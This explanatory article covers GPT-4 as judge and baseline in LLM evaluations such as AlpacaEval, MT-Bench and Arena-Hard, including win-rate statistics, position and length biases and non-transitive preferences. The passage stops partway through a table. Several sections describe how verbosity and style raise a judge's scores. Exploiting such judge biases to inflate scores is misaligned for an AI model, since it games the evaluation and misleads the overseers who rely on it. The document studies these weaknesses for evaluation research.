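# GPT-4 as judge and baseline in alignment evaluations: what its win rates measure and how they have been checked

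## How GPT-4 became the standard grader

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Within weeks, researchers were showing it answers from other models and asking which was better. In these evaluations, the model that compares the answers is the judge, the model being evaluated is the candidate, and a fixed model whose stored answers are used for comparison is the baseline. A verdict is the judge's decision on one pair of answers to one prompt. The candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's, with a tie counting as half. From 2023 on, many claims that a training method had made a language model better aligned relied on a win rate with GPT-4 as judge, and often as baseline too. OpenAI has since shut down the snapshots (dated, fixed versions of GPT-4) used to produce those win rates.

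### Preference training and the missing answer key

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Preference training is one of the main remedies. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and train the model to make answers like the better one more probable and answers like the worse one less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict them, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model and fits the language model to the labelled pairs directly. Another language model can also supply the labels, and the method is then called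 RLAIF. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, still describe RLHF and RLAIF as the predominant way to train for tasks where nobody can check the output directly.

In these evaluations, "aligned" often means little more than giving answers that people prefer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of GPT-4 as a judge, focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety.

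Older tests were of little use for judging conversation. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's grade for its conversation rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. This can be read as proof of the paper's main argument, that the exam misses what users care about. Zheng and colleagues also remarked that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 likes, and it is hard to separate the two readings using these figures alone.

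Unlike multiple-choice exams, open-ended requests have no answer key. MT-Bench, the test that Zheng and colleagues built, includes a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii and a follow-up request to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how far an answer overlaps with a reference answer, but a good blog post may share very few phrases with the reference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that metrics that use neural networks to compare meaning also have trouble, because it is difficult to collect references that cover the range of valid answers. The remaining option is to put two answers side by side and ask somebody which is better.

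### Asking people

Human grading works, but it is slow. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and collected around 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. AlpacaEval's developers at Stanford paid crowd workers $21 an hour and estimated that 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and took roughly ten hours of work. At that rate, one human pass over the benchmark's 805 prompts would cost about $240 and take one person a full working day. A team could afford that once, but comparing every intermediate version of a model during training requires dozens of passes.

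The usual human benchmark is Arena, a public platform that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Zheng and colleagues collected around 30,000 votes in the first month. The platform uses the votes to compute a rating for each model, and the gap between two models' ratings gives the expected win rate of one over the other. Arena has since grown much larger. When it released the full history of its leaderboards, they covered almost three years, ten separate arenas and hundreds of models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists newly added models such as Gemini 4.

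Dubois and colleagues treat Arena, the largest public source of human comparisons, as a "silver standard" rather than a perfect one, because internet users may vote on surface features and miss factual errors. They also note that it cannot replace automatic tests, because developers cannot run live votes by thousands of strangers each time they change a training setting.

### From Vicuna to Arena-Hard

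An early use of GPT-4 as a grader came on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the model's release. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and advisers at several American universities, had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. To evaluate the resulting chatbot, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and collected answers from Vicuna and four other systems. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt, and GPT-4 graded each out of ten.

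GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92%, and the Vicuna team announced a chatbot with 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Their own table gave some reason for this caution, because Vicuna's score depended on which model it was compared with. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna's total was 704 when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of Alpaca, a weaker model, and 638 when it compared them with ChatGPT's.

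Several members of the team then wrote a more formal study, with Zheng as first author. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, again has 80 questions in eight categories, but this time people wrote them, and each has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each of the two turns from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades. Zheng and colleagues also found pairwise comparison workable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They noted that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge changes.

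The study also helps explain why GPT-4 became the standard grader. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Inconsistent verdicts on about a third of the pairs are far from ideal, but these were close calls and the other two models did much worse.

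AlpacaEval, also from 2023, turned the idea into a public leaderboard. It grew out of a tool for developing Stanford's Alpaca model and compares every candidate with a single baseline on 805 fixed instructions. The first version used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, as the baseline. Better models soon beat that baseline nearly every time (GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%), which left little room to rank anything stronger. Version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor, both judge and baseline, and the leaderboard lists the 6 November 2023 snapshot for both.

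Papers on training methods began reporting GPT-4 win rates almost at once. Rafailov and colleagues used them when they introduced DPO. Zheng and colleagues could already cite ten other works that had tried a language model as judge, including the papers on QLoRA, a memory-efficient way to fine-tune large models, and LIMA, an experiment in fine-tuning on a small set of examples. Later authors mostly didn't need to design their own comparisons, because they could run their model through an existing benchmark and report its score beside those of other models.

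One such benchmark was Arena-Hard, which the group behind Arena published in April 2024. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they made it. They sorted 200,000 prompts from Arena users into some 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score every prompt on seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They then drew 250 high-scoring topics and took two prompts from each, which gave them 500 mostly technical questions. In its announcement, Arena named gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge (the same snapshot AlpacaEval 2 used) and GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, as the baseline.

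The second version of Arena-Hard moved away from GPT-4. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5, a Google model, as the official judge, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and, as Liu and colleagues report, Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative-writing prompts.

| Benchmark | Judge | Baseline |
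|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | none (grades from 1 to 10) |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Gemini 2.5 (official) or GPT-4.1 (default in the code) | o3-mini (hard prompts), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative writing) |

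Some papers use judges other than these defaults. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on a training method that combines human feedback with checkable rewards, used the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo for MT-Bench, GPT-4o for a third benchmark called WildBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Arena-Hard v2. Readers comparing scores across papers therefore need to check the judge as well as the benchmark.

### Why researchers adopted it

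GPT-4 became the standard grader first of all because it was cheaper and faster than human raters. AlpacaEval's developers reported that 1,000 verdicts from GPT-4 cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes, compared with $300 and ten hours for people. With AlpacaEval 2, a complete evaluation cost less than $10 and took less than three minutes. Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model. At these prices, a university group could afford to test each variant of a method, which few could have done with human raters.

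The numbers were also easier to reproduce. Two groups using the same prompts, stored baseline answers and GPT-4 snapshot should get nearly the same results, with less variation than if they hired different crowd workers. The AlpacaEval developers measured this by collecting four verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. One person's choice differed from the most common choice of the other three 34% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4. Some variation remained even with random sampling turned off, when Arena found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts still differed slightly between runs. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since a judge may repeat the same error.

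Researchers also had evidence that GPT-4 mostly agreed with people. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, it did so more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues had reason to expect some agreement, because developers often train models like GPT-4 with RLHF, so human preferences have already shaped the judge. GPT-4 also wrote out its reasons, which researchers could inspect when a verdict looked odd.

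The AlpacaEval developers recommended their tool for quick, repeated checks during development, but advised against using it to replace human evaluation in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. They warned that it may favour style over factual accuracy and that it does not measure the risks a model could pose.

### The four roles of GPT-4

Besides serving as judge and baseline, the two roles in the table, GPT-4 also wrote reference answers. Zheng and colleagues found that it sometimes approved a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was judging misled it. So they had GPT-4 solve the problem first and put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. In a small test of ten questions, each judged in both answer orders, this reduced the failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Arena-Hard applies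 a version of this to every prompt. Its instructions, which *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a recent variant of DPO, reprints in full, tell the judge to write its own answer first and then compare both assistants' answers with it. The judge therefore uses its own idea of a good answer to reach a verdict even when another model is the baseline.

GPT-4's fourth role was to supply training data. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's output was common from the start. The Alpaca team used 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, and the Vicuna team used ChatGPT's replies to its users. Once GPT-4 was available, developers used its answers in the same way. Models can also supply preference labels, as in AlpacaFarm, a Stanford simulator in which language models stand in for human raters. The AlpacaEval developers cautioned early on that a GPT-4 judge may be biased towards models fine-tuned on GPT-4's output.

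One model often held several of these roles in the same experiment. In AlpacaEval 2, the same snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged them against the candidate's. In Arena-Hard v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo helped to select the questions, wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, with an older GPT-4 as the baseline. If the candidate's developers had also trained it on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4 filled all four roles, and no person took part in the grading after Arena users wrote the prompts.

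## How a win rate against GPT-4 is computed and what it says

An AlpacaEval 2 win rate is the average of 805 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each prompt. Each number comes from a single call to GPT-4 Turbo.

### One comparison in AlpacaEval 2

One of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is "How did US states get their names?" GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, answered it once, and the developers stored the answer so that every candidate is compared with the same text. The stored answer is an overview with bold headings, and it tentatively traces the name Alabama to a Choctaw expression for "thicket clearers". In the developers' published example, the candidate is an older version of GPT-4. Its answer is a plainer numbered list that traces Alabama's name to Choctaw words for "plant gatherers".

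The software inserts the prompt and both answers into a fixed instruction, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full. It states that the results will go into a leaderboard "reflecting the most accurate and human-preferred answers" and that the judge should choose by "quality and relevance". The answers are labelled "m" and "M", so the judge does not see which models wrote them. The judge must reply with one label and nothing else. The instruction does not define quality or mention honesty or harm.

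Judges tend to favour the answer shown first, so the software shuffles the order. According to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a mirror of the project's documentation, the shuffle depends only on the text of the prompt. If the baseline's answer comes first on the question about US states for one candidate, it comes first on that question for every candidate.

The judge replies with a single token (a word or a piece of one), which is the label of one of the two answers. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, so the software can use the probabilities of both labels instead of recording only the one chosen. It rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If GPT-4 Turbo gives the candidate's label a probability of 0.60 and the baseline's 0.20, the candidate scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Two identical answers score 0.5 each.

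The win rate is then the plain average

w = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805,

where each p is the candidate's share on one prompt. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. Anyone recomputing w from the published files will find each verdict stored as a number from 1 (baseline preferred) to 2 (candidate preferred), from which they need to subtract 1. One line of the documentation has this the wrong way round and attributes the resulting probability to the baseline.

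A candidate can therefore get a win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2 either by winning on 30% of the prompts or by receiving 0.3 on every prompt and winning none. The first version of AlpacaEval scored each prompt as a win, a loss or, for identical answers, half a win, so its percentage was a share of prompts. Since March 2024, the leaderboard has also shown, by default, a figure corrected for the length of the answers.

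The default judge gives no explanation, so for the question about US states the developers used a variant that writes a short one before choosing. It chose the baseline, citing its detail, bold headings and wider range of examples, and described the losing answer as accurate but less comprehensive. The explanation didn't mention that the two answers disagreed about Alabama.

### Scores in MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

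MT-Bench's usual score is an average grade out of ten, not a win rate. Zheng and colleagues ask GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to explain each grade briefly. GPT-4 sees the whole conversation when it grades the answer to the follow-up question. When Zheng and colleagues tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes misidentified which earlier answer the user was referring to, and in one case it marked down an assistant for correctly continuing its own list. The average grades were 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, 6.39 for the best Vicuna, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4 itself.

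Zheng and colleagues called the judge twice for each pairwise comparison, with the answers in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and a split counted as a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, this rule gives the same result on average as AlpacaEval's random order. For example, an answer that wins only when it comes first gets 0.5 under the two-call rule, while under random order it gets 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The two-call rule costs twice as much but is less noisy. The results differ if researchers drop the ties, as Zheng and colleagues did in some of their analyses, because this excludes the closest comparisons.

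Arena-Hard also uses both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts on its 500 prompts. To penalize a bad loss more than a narrow one, Li and colleagues have the judge choose one of five grades, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. The final number therefore depends on how large a model's wins and losses are as well as how many it has. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists average grades for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest at 0.79. If the five grades are evenly spaced on that scale, a model that was slightly better on every prompt would get only 0.75.

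Li and colleagues turn the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each model i a strength β and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. This is useful when many models have been compared with each other. In Arena-Hard, every model is compared with the same baseline, so a candidate's best-fitting strength relative to the baseline is ln(w / (1 − w)), where w is its win rate. Li and colleagues would have got the same order by sorting the models by win rate.

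### The order of the answers

The main evidence for swapping the order of the answers is a test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged pairs of very similar answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question. GPT-4 kept the same verdict on 65.0% of the pairs when their order was swapped. It favoured whichever answer came first on 30.0% and whichever came second on 5.0%.

In one of their examples, a different pair of models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 judged whichever answer came first to be more detailed and to cover a wider range of topics. Its written explanations look reasonable in both cases, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

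The prompt already included an instruction to avoid position bias. A shorter prompt without that instruction (and without the request for an explanation) gave 62.5% consistency, so the instruction can't have helped much. Adding three worked examples raised consistency to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive and left GPT-4's agreement with human raters about the same. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias comes from the training data or from the left-to-right way these models process text, but they tested neither explanation.

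How much order matters depends on the type of question and on how far apart the models are in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86% of pairs in mathematics and coding, 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Its consistency was 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a base model with no conversational training, and 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. GPT-4 is therefore least consistent when researchers use it to compare two variants of one training method on open-ended prompts.

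Randomizing the order of the answers stops position bias from favoring one side, but the bias still pulls every win rate towards 50%. Suppose that the order decides 35% of the verdicts, and that the candidate wins 70% of the rest. Its win rate is then 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 50% = 63%. This pull towards 50% may be fair when the two answers are about equal, but when one is better, it hides part of the difference.

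### Reference answers

GPT-4's judgments in mathematics were highly consistent but could still be wrong. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked separately. When judging an answer of $295, however, it worked out $100 + $90 + $90 and gave the total as $295.

In the ten-question test, asking GPT-4 to solve the problem in the same reply before grading reduced its failures from 14 in 20 to 6. In some of those 6, it copied a mistake from one of the answers into its own working. It failed only 3 times when given a reference answer that it had written in a separate call, without seeing the two answers.

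Arena-Hard's judge writes its own solution with both answers already in the prompt, which is closer to the version with 6 failures than to the one with 3. AlpacaEval 2's default judge gets no reference solution and replies with a single token, so it cannot write out any working. Ten questions are too few to estimate a failure rate for either benchmark, but the test gives some reason to doubt such a judge's verdicts on calculations.

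The reference in this method is GPT-4's own answer, so the method fixes only errors that GPT-4 would not make when solving the problem alone. If GPT-4 gets the problem wrong, the judge compares both answers with a wrong solution, and may mark down a correct answer and approve one that contains GPT-4's mistake. A candidate that is better at mathematics than GPT-4 therefore gets little credit for the problems that it solves and GPT-4 does not. Open-ended prompts have no correct solution in the way that mathematics problems do, so the reference is just another answer in GPT-4's style, and comparing with it may favour candidates that cover the same points in a similar way.

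### Sampling error

Benchmarks usually report a standard error with the win rate. It estimates how much the average would typically move if the developers had drawn a different set of prompts of the same kind. AlpacaEval's developers compute it in the usual way, by dividing the standard deviation of the verdicts by the square root of their number. If every verdict is 0 or 1, this comes to

SE = √(w(1 − w) / N).

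A win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 805) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. For AlpacaEval 2 this is an upper limit, because verdicts between 0 and 1 vary less than verdicts of exactly 0 or 1 with the same average. The conventional 95% interval, two standard errors on either side, runs from about 27% to 33%. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the same formula gives 2.0 points. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 250 prompts in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, for which the formula gives 2.9 points.

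Papers on training methods often claim gains of a few points, so the error of a difference matters more than the error of a single score. For two candidates near 30%, the error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if their results were independent. They usually aren't, because both candidates answer the same prompts and tend to do badly on the same ones. A paired test, which compares the candidates prompt by prompt, accounts for this and can detect smaller differences. AlpacaEval's developers used such a test on the first version of the benchmark and found that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. But those models' win rates ranged from roughly 15% to 95%, so the result is weak evidence that 150 prompts could separate two versions of one model that differ by two points.

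Li and colleagues estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the verdicts at random many times and recomputing the scores. Among 20 leading models, the share of pairs whose 95% intervals did not overlap was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction and 22.6% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench scores therefore do not reliably separate most pairs of strong models.

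The standard error covers chance variation in the choice of prompts and in anything else that affects each prompt separately, such as the shuffled order of the answers. It does not cover errors that always go in the same direction. If GPT-4 Turbo's preference for some style adds five points to a candidate's win rate, using a hundred times as many prompts would reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.16 but would not remove the five-point error. The 805 prompts are also not a random sample of what people ask. AlpacaEval's developers took them from five existing datasets and warn that they may not represent advanced use.

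### What the percentage refers to

A win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2 means that GPT-4 Turbo, judging with AlpacaEval's instruction, gave the candidate model's answers an average score of 0.3 against GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers to the benchmark's 805 prompts. A different judge, instruction, baseline or set of prompts could change the win rate.

The effect of the baseline is the easiest to see. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Vicuna-13B won 70.4% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. In the AlpacaEval 2 results that Xu and colleagues used, its win rate against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline is below 7%. The judge also changed between versions, but most of a drop that large must come from the stronger baseline.

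A win rate also depends on the prompts, the instruction given to the judge, and the judge model. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, Vicuna-13B's average win rate was 47.5% on humanities questions and 18.0% on mathematics, so a benchmark with more mathematics would have given it a much lower overall win rate. GPT-4's consistency on the order test fell from 65.0% to 51.2% when Zheng and colleagues asked it to score both answers instead of choosing one. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, and its results are not comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

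A win rate is relative to the baseline, so it doesn't measure the share of users who would be satisfied with the candidate's answers. A model could answer all 805 prompts well and still score 30% because the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, usually gave slightly better answers. It could also score 60% with many bad answers if the baseline's were worse.

A higher win rate supports the claim that a training method moved the model's answers in a direction this judge prefers. Papers on alignment methods report win rates, but they do not measure how much of a model's behaviour is aligned. The procedure does not test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth under pressure or behaves the same when it is not being observed.

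### Why points are not equal steps

A gain of five points is a bigger achievement in some parts of the scale than in others. This becomes clearer after converting win rates to Elo, the rating system from chess, which Arena's ratings resemble. In Elo, a difference of D points between two players corresponds to an expected win rate of w = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)).

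Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds about 70 Elo points. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 130, though the increase is half as many percentage points. To make that second gain, the candidate must halve its losses, from one comparison in ten to one in twenty.

| Win rate | Elo points above the baseline | Standard error with 805 prompts | The same error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.8 points | 12 |
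| 60% | 70 | 1.7 points | 12 |
| 80% | 241 | 1.4 points | 15 |
| 90% | 382 | 1.1 points | 20 |
| 95% | 512 | 0.8 points | 28 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.4 points | 62 |

The Elo scale is symmetric, so the same holds for weak candidates. An improvement from 5% to 10% against GPT-4 Turbo is as large in Elo terms as one from 90% to 95%. A reported gain of five points is therefore a much larger improvement for a small model starting at 5% than for a model starting at 45%, where it is worth about 35 Elo points.

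These Elo points are on the judge's own scale and can't be read as Arena ratings. In Xu and colleagues' data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a win rate of 22.1% against GPT-4 Turbo without the length correction, which puts it 219 points behind. In the Arena ratings they used, which adjust for style, the same two models are 34 points apart, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 45%. Arena users ask different questions, so the two figures need not match exactly, but part of the gap comes from GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge. With the length correction, the win rate rises to 35.3% and the distance falls to about 105 points. The judge may also favour a baseline that it wrote.

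### When the baseline falls behind

The last column of the table shows why a benchmark becomes less able to distinguish models as they improve. As a candidate's win rate approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks in percentage points, which makes the result look more precise, but grows in Elo points. A two-point difference in win rate corresponds to 14 Elo points near 50% but 92 between 95% and 97%, so models that differ a great deal in strength can have almost the same win rate.

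On the first version of AlpacaEval, ChatGPT's win rate of 86.1% was only nine percentage points below GPT-4's, but that gap corresponds to about 206 Elo points.

Judge errors compound the problem by capping the win rate. If GPT-4 picks the wrong answer at random on 5% of prompts, a candidate whose answers are always better wins only 95% of comparisons. Near that cap, the remaining losses depend more on the judge's mistakes than on the candidate. Comparing candidates with a weak baseline can show that both beat a poor answer, but it can't show which of two excellent answers is better, even with more prompts, because the judge never sees them side by side.

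The only real fix is a stronger baseline, but scores against a new baseline can't be compared with older ones. AlpacaEval 2's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from November 2023. Klu reports that the developers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024 and that it contains no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Those models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo would probably have the same problem as GPT-4's win rate against text-davinci-003.

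The regression behind AlpacaEval's length correction can also predict a model's win rate against a baseline it was never compared with. This assumes that results against one baseline carry over to another.

### When preferences go in circles

Ranking models against a single baseline relies on the judge's preferences being transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the judge instead prefers C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, the order of the models depends on which one is the baseline.

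Xu and colleagues, from University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on AlpacaEval and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They took 20 models listed on both AlpacaEval and Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 snapshot) compare every pair of models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. They repeated part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.

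The first test covered single prompts, using four sets of three models. When the three models were far apart in quality (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B), GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts. When they were close (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and the March 2023 GPT-4), the figure was 8.5%, or 68 prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was between 21% and 23% in all four sets.

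These figures include more than full circles, because Xu and colleagues treated any verdict between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and also counted cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A only tying with C. Without the tie band, GPT-4 Turbo's rate falls to between 0.2% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to between 0.2% and 2.0%. The apparent gap between the two judges therefore depends heavily on how one counts ties. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly chose by position, so averaging over both orders left many of its verdicts near 0.5. Xu and colleagues also used a measure that needs no cut-off, based on how far each win rate lies from the one predicted from the other two. GPT-3.5 Turbo was still clearly the less consistent judge on that measure.

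Most of the inconsistency seems to come from position bias. In the set of three close models, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one verdict on 67 of the 68 non-transitive prompts. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, since some non-transitive cases remain on prompts where order made no difference. But this set had only one such case among 217 prompts, which is weak evidence that the judge's own reasoning is circular.

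Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria for each prompt lowered the number slightly, from 68 to 64. Arena-Hard's judge reasons before its verdict and may declare a tie. In these tests, the number stayed higher than without reasoning even when a reasoning judge could declare ties. Xu and colleagues tested only AlpacaEval's prompts, so their results don't show how common the problem is in Arena-Hard.

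They then looked at win rates over the whole benchmark. With both orders and four calls per comparison, they found no circle among the 20 models, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

A circle did appear when they used only one call per comparison with the answers in random order, which is closer to how AlpacaEval normally works. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the uncorrected win rates of these three models are between 26.5% and 29.7%, with standard errors of up to 1.6 points. A circle among models this close could easily be chance.

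Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models held the same position in every ranking. Between any two rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept their position. This is a strict test, since two neighbours trading places counts as two changes, and sampling error alone would have caused some of the changes. Still, a claim that one model ranks one place above another may depend on which model supplied the baseline answers.

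Win rates can also form a cycle when the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose the judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. It can arise whenever models have different strengths, for example if one is better at code and another at essays, so a more consistent judge would not necessarily remove the dependence on the baseline.

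### Tournaments instead of a single baseline

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other model on all prompts. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into one rating per model. The fit matters here because each rating depends on 19 opponents instead of one. The data still contain circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), but no single opponent's peculiarities decide the order.

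They measured the benefit by comparing the rankings with Arena's style-controlled ranking of September 2024, using two standard measures of rank similarity. With the length correction, Spearman's correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's from 82.1% to 86.3%. Without it, Spearman's rose from 81.4% to 85.4% and Kendall's from 63.2% to 68.4%.

Kendall's measure depends only on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite orders. Twenty models form 190 pairs. With the length correction, AlpacaEval's ranking disagreed with Arena's on 17 pairs, and the tournament's ranking disagreed with Arena's on 13. Without the correction, the numbers were 35 and 30. Using the tournament therefore reduced the disagreements by four or five, while the length correction alone reduced them by 18, so the length correction is probably the better choice if only one improvement is possible.

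The tournament is also expensive. Ranking 20 models takes 190 match-ups, each on all prompts, whereas using one of the models as a single baseline takes 19. A research group with one new model would have to run it against every model already on the list instead of only the baseline. At AlpacaEval's price of just under $10 per match-up, that could cost nearly $200 for a list of 20.

To reduce this, Xu and colleagues designed a version with fewer match-ups, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) after the Swiss system in chess. A new model first plays a random opponent and receives a provisional rating. It then repeatedly plays the model whose rating is closest to its own, and its rating is updated after each match-up. The number of match-ups grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so a list of 20 requires five. In 2,000 trials for each size of model pool, SWIM's rankings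 matched Arena's about as well as the full tournament's did, though Xu and colleagues did not test SWIM with the length correction.

A model's win rate against a fixed baseline stays the same when other models join the leaderboard, whereas tournament ratings can shift with every new entrant. This makes a fixed baseline convenient for papers, because later authors can quote the published win rate.

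Adding opponents does not correct for the judge's preferences, because the same judge decides every match. Without the length correction, Yi-Large, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, won the tournament ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. With the correction, it dropped to fourth. Arena's users ranked it sixth of the 20.

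## How length and format move the score

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges would prefer padded answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so the answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%, or 2 of 23.

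The test made GPT-4 look less sensitive to length than it is. It used only 23 answers, and a result of 2 out of 23 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also easy to spot, because each padded answer contained the same list twice. In practice, models that write long answers add background, examples and caveats, which GPT-4 does reward. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of lengthening, with GPT-4 Turbo as candidate, baseline and judge. Pasting the model's answer three times in a row lowered its win rate below 50%, while asking it for detailed answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary ones to 65.8%.

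They also had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's prompts at five set lengths and compared the results with its stored answers, which average 364 words. The last column gives the win rates after AlpacaEval's length correction.

| Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
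| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

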